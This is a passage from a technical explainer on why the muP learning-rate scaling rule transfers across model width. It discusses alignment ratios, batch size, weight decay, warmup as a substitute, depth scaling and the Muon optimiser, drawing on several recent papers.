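Kosson and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, measured the alignments in LLaMA-style models with widths from 128 to 2,048, the largest of which had about a billion parameters. They trained the models for 20,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens. The alignment ratio started at a value that depended on width, as muP requires, but quickly fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide models, with or without weight decay.

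The main reason is the batch size. The update to a row of weights is a scaled copy of the input when there is one example, and a sum of $B$ such copies when the batch has $B$ tokens. Only one of those copies comes from any given token, and the others overlap with that token's input by chance. Each chance overlap is about $1/\sqrt{C}$ as strong as the token's own contribution, but $B$ of them with random signs add up to about $\sqrt{B/C}$ times that contribution.

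The batches contained 1,048,576 tokens, while no layer had more than 6,144 inputs. Together, the chance overlaps are 13 times as strong as the token's own contribution at a width of 6,144, and 90 times as strong at a width of 128. Theorists derived muP for the opposite case, in which the width goes to infinity while the batch size stays fixed.

The premise can still hold for a while if the tokens' gradients agree. In a simplified model of plain gradient descent, Kosson and colleagues found that

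$$\alpha_{\Delta W} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{B} + \frac{\varphi}{1+\varphi}},$$

where $\varphi$ is the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared size of the average gradient divided by the average squared deviation from it. Dividing by the alignment of random weights gives the following ratios for a batch of this size:

| Signal-to-noise ratio $\varphi$ | Alignment ratio, width 128 | Alignment ratio, width 2,048 |
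|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In the top row, the ratio is four times as large in the wider model, which matches the assumption behind muP. In the bottom row, it is nearly the same at both widths. Early agreement between gradients makes sense in a language model, because the model first learns word frequencies, which are useful in every context. When it later learns rarer patterns, the gradients from different tokens probably point in more varied directions.

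Measurements on another architecture gave a similar result. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) expresses alignment as an exponent, which is 1 for full alignment and 0.5 for none. In a 12-layer model, the exponents were much higher briefly at the start of training, then settled near 0.5 to 0.6.

### How weight decay overrides the rule

If the alignment ratio is about 1 at every width, the relative size of the updates should no longer shrink in wider models. Engineers who use muP still get good transfer, as long as they apply weight decay in a particular way.

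With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, decay shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step and updates grow them, until the two effects balance. After that, the size of an update relative to the weights is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, so it depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$.

Under standard weight decay, engineers divide $\eta$ by the increase in width and leave $\lambda$ alone. Under independent weight decay, they also multiply $\lambda$ by the increase in width, which keeps the product the same. For a model 16 times as wide, the relative updates compare with those of the narrow model as follows:

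| Scaling | Relative update at the start | Relative update after the weights settle |
|---|---|---|
| muP with standard decay | 1/4 as large | 1/4 as large |
| muP with independent decay | 1/4 as large | the same |
| No muP | 4 times as large | the same |

Independent decay gave better transfer than standard decay, even though it eventually cancels muP's prescription, which standard decay follows throughout training. With independent decay, the best base rate was 0.008 at both the smallest and the largest width. With standard decay, it rose from 0.008 to 0.064. Keeping updates the same size across widths once they settled would have required a sixteenfold rise, so the observed eightfold rise is roughly what Kosson and colleagues' account predicts.

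At the largest width, the lowest loss was almost the same with independent decay (2.801) as with standard decay (2.798). The type of decay therefore affects whether engineers can use a small model to find the best learning rate, but has little effect on the lowest loss the large model can reach.

Kosson and colleagues ran a cleaner test without weight decay. They used an optimiser that rescales the weights to a fixed size after each step, so the learning rate directly sets the size of each update relative to the weights. According to muP, the best learning rate should fall by a factor of 4 when the width increases 16-fold. In the longer runs, it stayed roughly constant.

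### A warmup in place of the rule

The last two rows of the table differ only early in training, when muP makes the updates 1/16 as large as they would otherwise be. Combined with independent decay, muP therefore works like an extra warmup. For a constant learning rate and an increase in width by a factor $m$, a simple model gives the size of the updates relative to a run without muP as

$$s_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (m^2 - 1)(1 - \eta\lambda)^{2t}}} .$$

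This starts at $1/m$ and approaches 1. If $m = 16$ and $\eta\lambda = 0.0004$, it reaches one half after about 5,600 steps. In the real runs the effect wore off sooner.

If muP is mainly a warmup, a suitable warmup should be able to replace it. Kosson and colleagues removed muP's scaling and tried several schedules:

| Method | Best rate, width 128 | Best rate, width 2,048 | Loss, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
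| muP with independent decay | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.792 |
| No muP, linear warmup for 10% of training | 0.008 | 0.004 | 2.785 |
| No muP, linear warmup for 50% | 0.016 | 0.004 | 2.808 |
| No muP, 10% linear plus a warmup based on $s_t$ | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.800 |
| No muP, 10% linear plus an exponential warmup for 50% | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.808 |

The two extra warmups kept the best learning rate constant, but a longer linear warmup did not. Kosson and colleagues suggest that linear schedules raise the learning rate too fast at the start, before the alignment ratio has fallen.

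As replacements for muP, both extra warmups gave slightly higher losses and were less stable at high learning rates, and they can need tuning of their own. They also slowed updates to every parameter, whereas muP slows only updates to the hidden and output matrices. The lowest loss in the table came from a run with neither muP nor an extra warmup, at half the narrow model's best learning rate. At this scale, muP's advantage was that it let engineers skip the learning-rate search on the large model and gave them more room for error.

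### Other rules that also transfer

*Tensor Programs V* argued that muP should be the only parametrisation that allows transfer across width. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, using tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They compared muP with three other parametrisations and derived separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden layers and readout in each. With those rates, and constants tuned on a smaller model, all four allowed transfer.

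The standard parametrisation even did better than muP, with its largest model reaching a loss of 2.572 compared with 2.590 for the best muP version. Everett and colleagues point out that the original GPT-3 comparison favoured muP, because only the muP model had separate learning rates for different layers and constants tuned at small scale.

Their recommended rule, which assumes full alignment between weights and updates, still divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width. They also derived a rule that assumes no alignment, in which the rate falls only as $1/\sqrt{C}$. The alignments they measured lay between these two cases and changed a lot during training. Under Adam, the no-alignment rule gave slightly lower losses in three of the four parametrisations, but its best base rate drifted with width. The full-alignment rule transferred better, although its assumption was wrong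 for most of training.

These main experiments used no weight decay, so independent decay can't explain the transfer. Kosson and colleagues propose another mechanism for such cases, in which the weights keep growing until the accumulated updates outweigh the initial values. The weights and each new update are then both proportional to the learning rate, so the size of the update relative to the weights no longer depends on the learning rate. This again cancels muP's scaling late in training, though with less control.

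In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) reply more directly to Kosson and colleagues. They identified four differences between muP and the standard parametrisation and trained models of up to about a billion parameters with all 16 combinations. Nearly all of muP's advantage came from its higher learning rate for the embeddings. Giving the standard parametrisation the same embedding rate removed its training instabilities and made its hyperparameters transfer about as well as muP's.

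Kalra and Barkeshli also found that weight decay made the loss easier to predict across widths but couldn't fix an unstable parametrisation, and that some stable parametrisations transferred well without weight decay. This seems to contradict Kosson and colleagues, but the two studies changed different things. Kalra and Barkeshli's standard parametrisation already divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the width and uses independent scaling for weight decay. Kosson and colleagues tested those two choices while holding the embedding rate fixed. Both could be right, since the embedding rate may cause one problem and the size of the hidden layers' updates late in training another.

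*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) also reports transfer without weight decay. At the recommended rate, weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4% in models of widths 256 and 1,024. But these runs lasted only 2,000 steps, too few for weight decay to take effect at the larger width. They provide little evidence about the late phase of training, where Kosson and colleagues think weight decay matters most.

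Transfer across width also doesn't determine the best learning rate for a longer run. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found good transfer across width with muP, but the best rate fell as training got longer. It proposes a cube-root rule, under which a run four times as long would use a rate about 37% lower.

### Deeper models and infinite limits

Similar reasoning applies to depth. Suppose a model has $L$ layers, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. At initialisation the outputs are random, so the size of their sum grows as $\sqrt{L}$, and multiplying each output by $1/\sqrt{L}$ keeps it constant. During training, the changes in the layers can reinforce one another, so their sum can grow as $L$. The learning rate must then fall with depth if the multiplier is $1/\sqrt{L}$, but can stay the same if it is $1/L$.

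Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared the two multipliers and called the rule with $1/L$ CompleteP. They argue that under the other rule, each layer's weights in a very deep model move so little that the layer stays in the lazy regime. Only CompleteP kept the best learning rate stable across models with 2 to 128 layers.

That first test used no weight decay and only 300 million tokens per model, or about 1,100 steps. The researchers then trained models of up to 1.9 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with tuned weight decay. The loss was much less sensitive to the learning rate in this setting, but CompleteP still outperformed muP. It needed 11.8% less computation for models of the best shape and 34.4% less for models with 179 layers. *Tensor Programs V* had found some transfer across depth in small transformers, but a later theoretical paper in the same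 series argued that true transfer was impossible.

Theorists can also follow training beyond the first steps by letting part of the model become infinitely large. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) uses a method from statistical physics in which the behaviour of single neurons averages out, leaving equations that depend on only a few collective quantities. These equations describe any fixed number of training steps, and the attention patterns can change throughout. Im and colleagues' theorem covered only five steps of their test model.

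If the dimension $d$ of each head's query and key vectors goes to infinity, stable training requires muP's division by $d$. All the heads in a layer then become identical, so the layer works like a single head. In vision transformers trained for 2,500 steps, differences between heads shrank as $d$ increased under muP's scaling. If the number of heads grows instead, the heads stay different and the model's overall output still becomes predictable. Engineers can therefore keep the heads from becoming identical by adding heads of a fixed size when they widen a model, as Everett, Kosson, Kalra and their colleagues did in all the width experiments above.

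These limits hold the batch size and the number of steps fixed while the model grows. They therefore follow training for longer than a calculation at initialisation does, but they don't cover batches much larger than the width, where muP's premise fails. Bordelon and colleagues found that finite models converged more slowly to the infinite-head limit after longer training.

### Muon and a premise that doesn't expire

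The alignment of an update is much easier to predict with Muon. The update's singular values are all about 1 before it is multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$, so for a square matrix it preserves the length of any input vector. The output therefore moves by $\eta$ times the length of the input, and the alignment is $1/\sqrt{C}$ at every step and batch size. Kosson and colleagues suggest that this may be why Muon needs less warmup.

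The learning rate for a square matrix should then not depend on width. For other shapes, a factor of $\sqrt{C_{\text{out}}/C_{\text{in}}}$ keeps the size of each output entry constant. *Extending µP* (2026) derives this rule and reports successful transfer in Llama 2 models.

A popular variant, Muon-Kimi, multiplies the update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(C_{\text{in}}, C_{\text{out}})}$ to match the typical size of Adam's updates, so engineers can reuse Adam's learning rates. If those rates fall as $1/C$, the combined step falls as $1/\sqrt{C}$, which is too fast according to the derivation. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) tested Muon-Kimi with this $1/C$ scaling and with no further scaling by width, and found that neither transferred but the rule with $\sqrt{C_{\text{out}}/C_{\text{in}}}$ did. *Spectral Condition for µP under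 Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) divides the Muon-Kimi rate by the square root of the width, which again makes the combined step independent of width.

Even so, *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) calls Muon's scaling unsettled. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that Muon's best learning rate shifted more with width than Adam's, though the loss was so flat near the best rate that reusing a rate from another width barely raised it. The paper attributes fast transfer under Adam to a low-rank structure in its updates, which Muon's may lack. Such structure might also help explain why the best learning rate stops changing at widths where the loss is still improving, a question *Tensor Programs V* left open. If a few strong directions determine the best rate, even a narrow model could contain them. Controlling the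 size of each update may therefore not be enough for transfer.

### What the rule's success is evidence for

muP makes an unusually precise prediction for a theory of early training, and the prediction often holds in models with billions of parameters. But a correct prediction supports the premises behind it only if other premises wouldn't have led to the same result. Here they would. A warmup, suitable weight decay, or weights that grow in proportion to the learning rate can all produce much the same behaviour later in training.

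The derivation is still useful early in training, when its premises are roughly true. A poor learning rate in that phase can also have lasting effects. When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered the embedding rate partway through training, earlier reductions did more damage, and a gap of 0.1 to 0.2 in the loss remained at the end. A rule that is right for the first few hundred steps could therefore be most of what is needed to choose a learning rate, as long as something else keeps later updates at a reasonable size.

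Engineers can keep using muP, but they can't use its derivation to predict when it will stop working. That depends on things the derivation leaves out, such as the type of weight decay, the length of training and the batch size relative to the width.

Reducing the batch size would be a good test of Kosson and colleagues' explanation. With only a few hundred tokens per batch and widths in the thousands, each token's own contribution should dominate the update again, and muP's premise should hold for much longer. Standard weight decay should then transfer better than it did with a million tokens per batch, and independent decay should lose some of its advantage.
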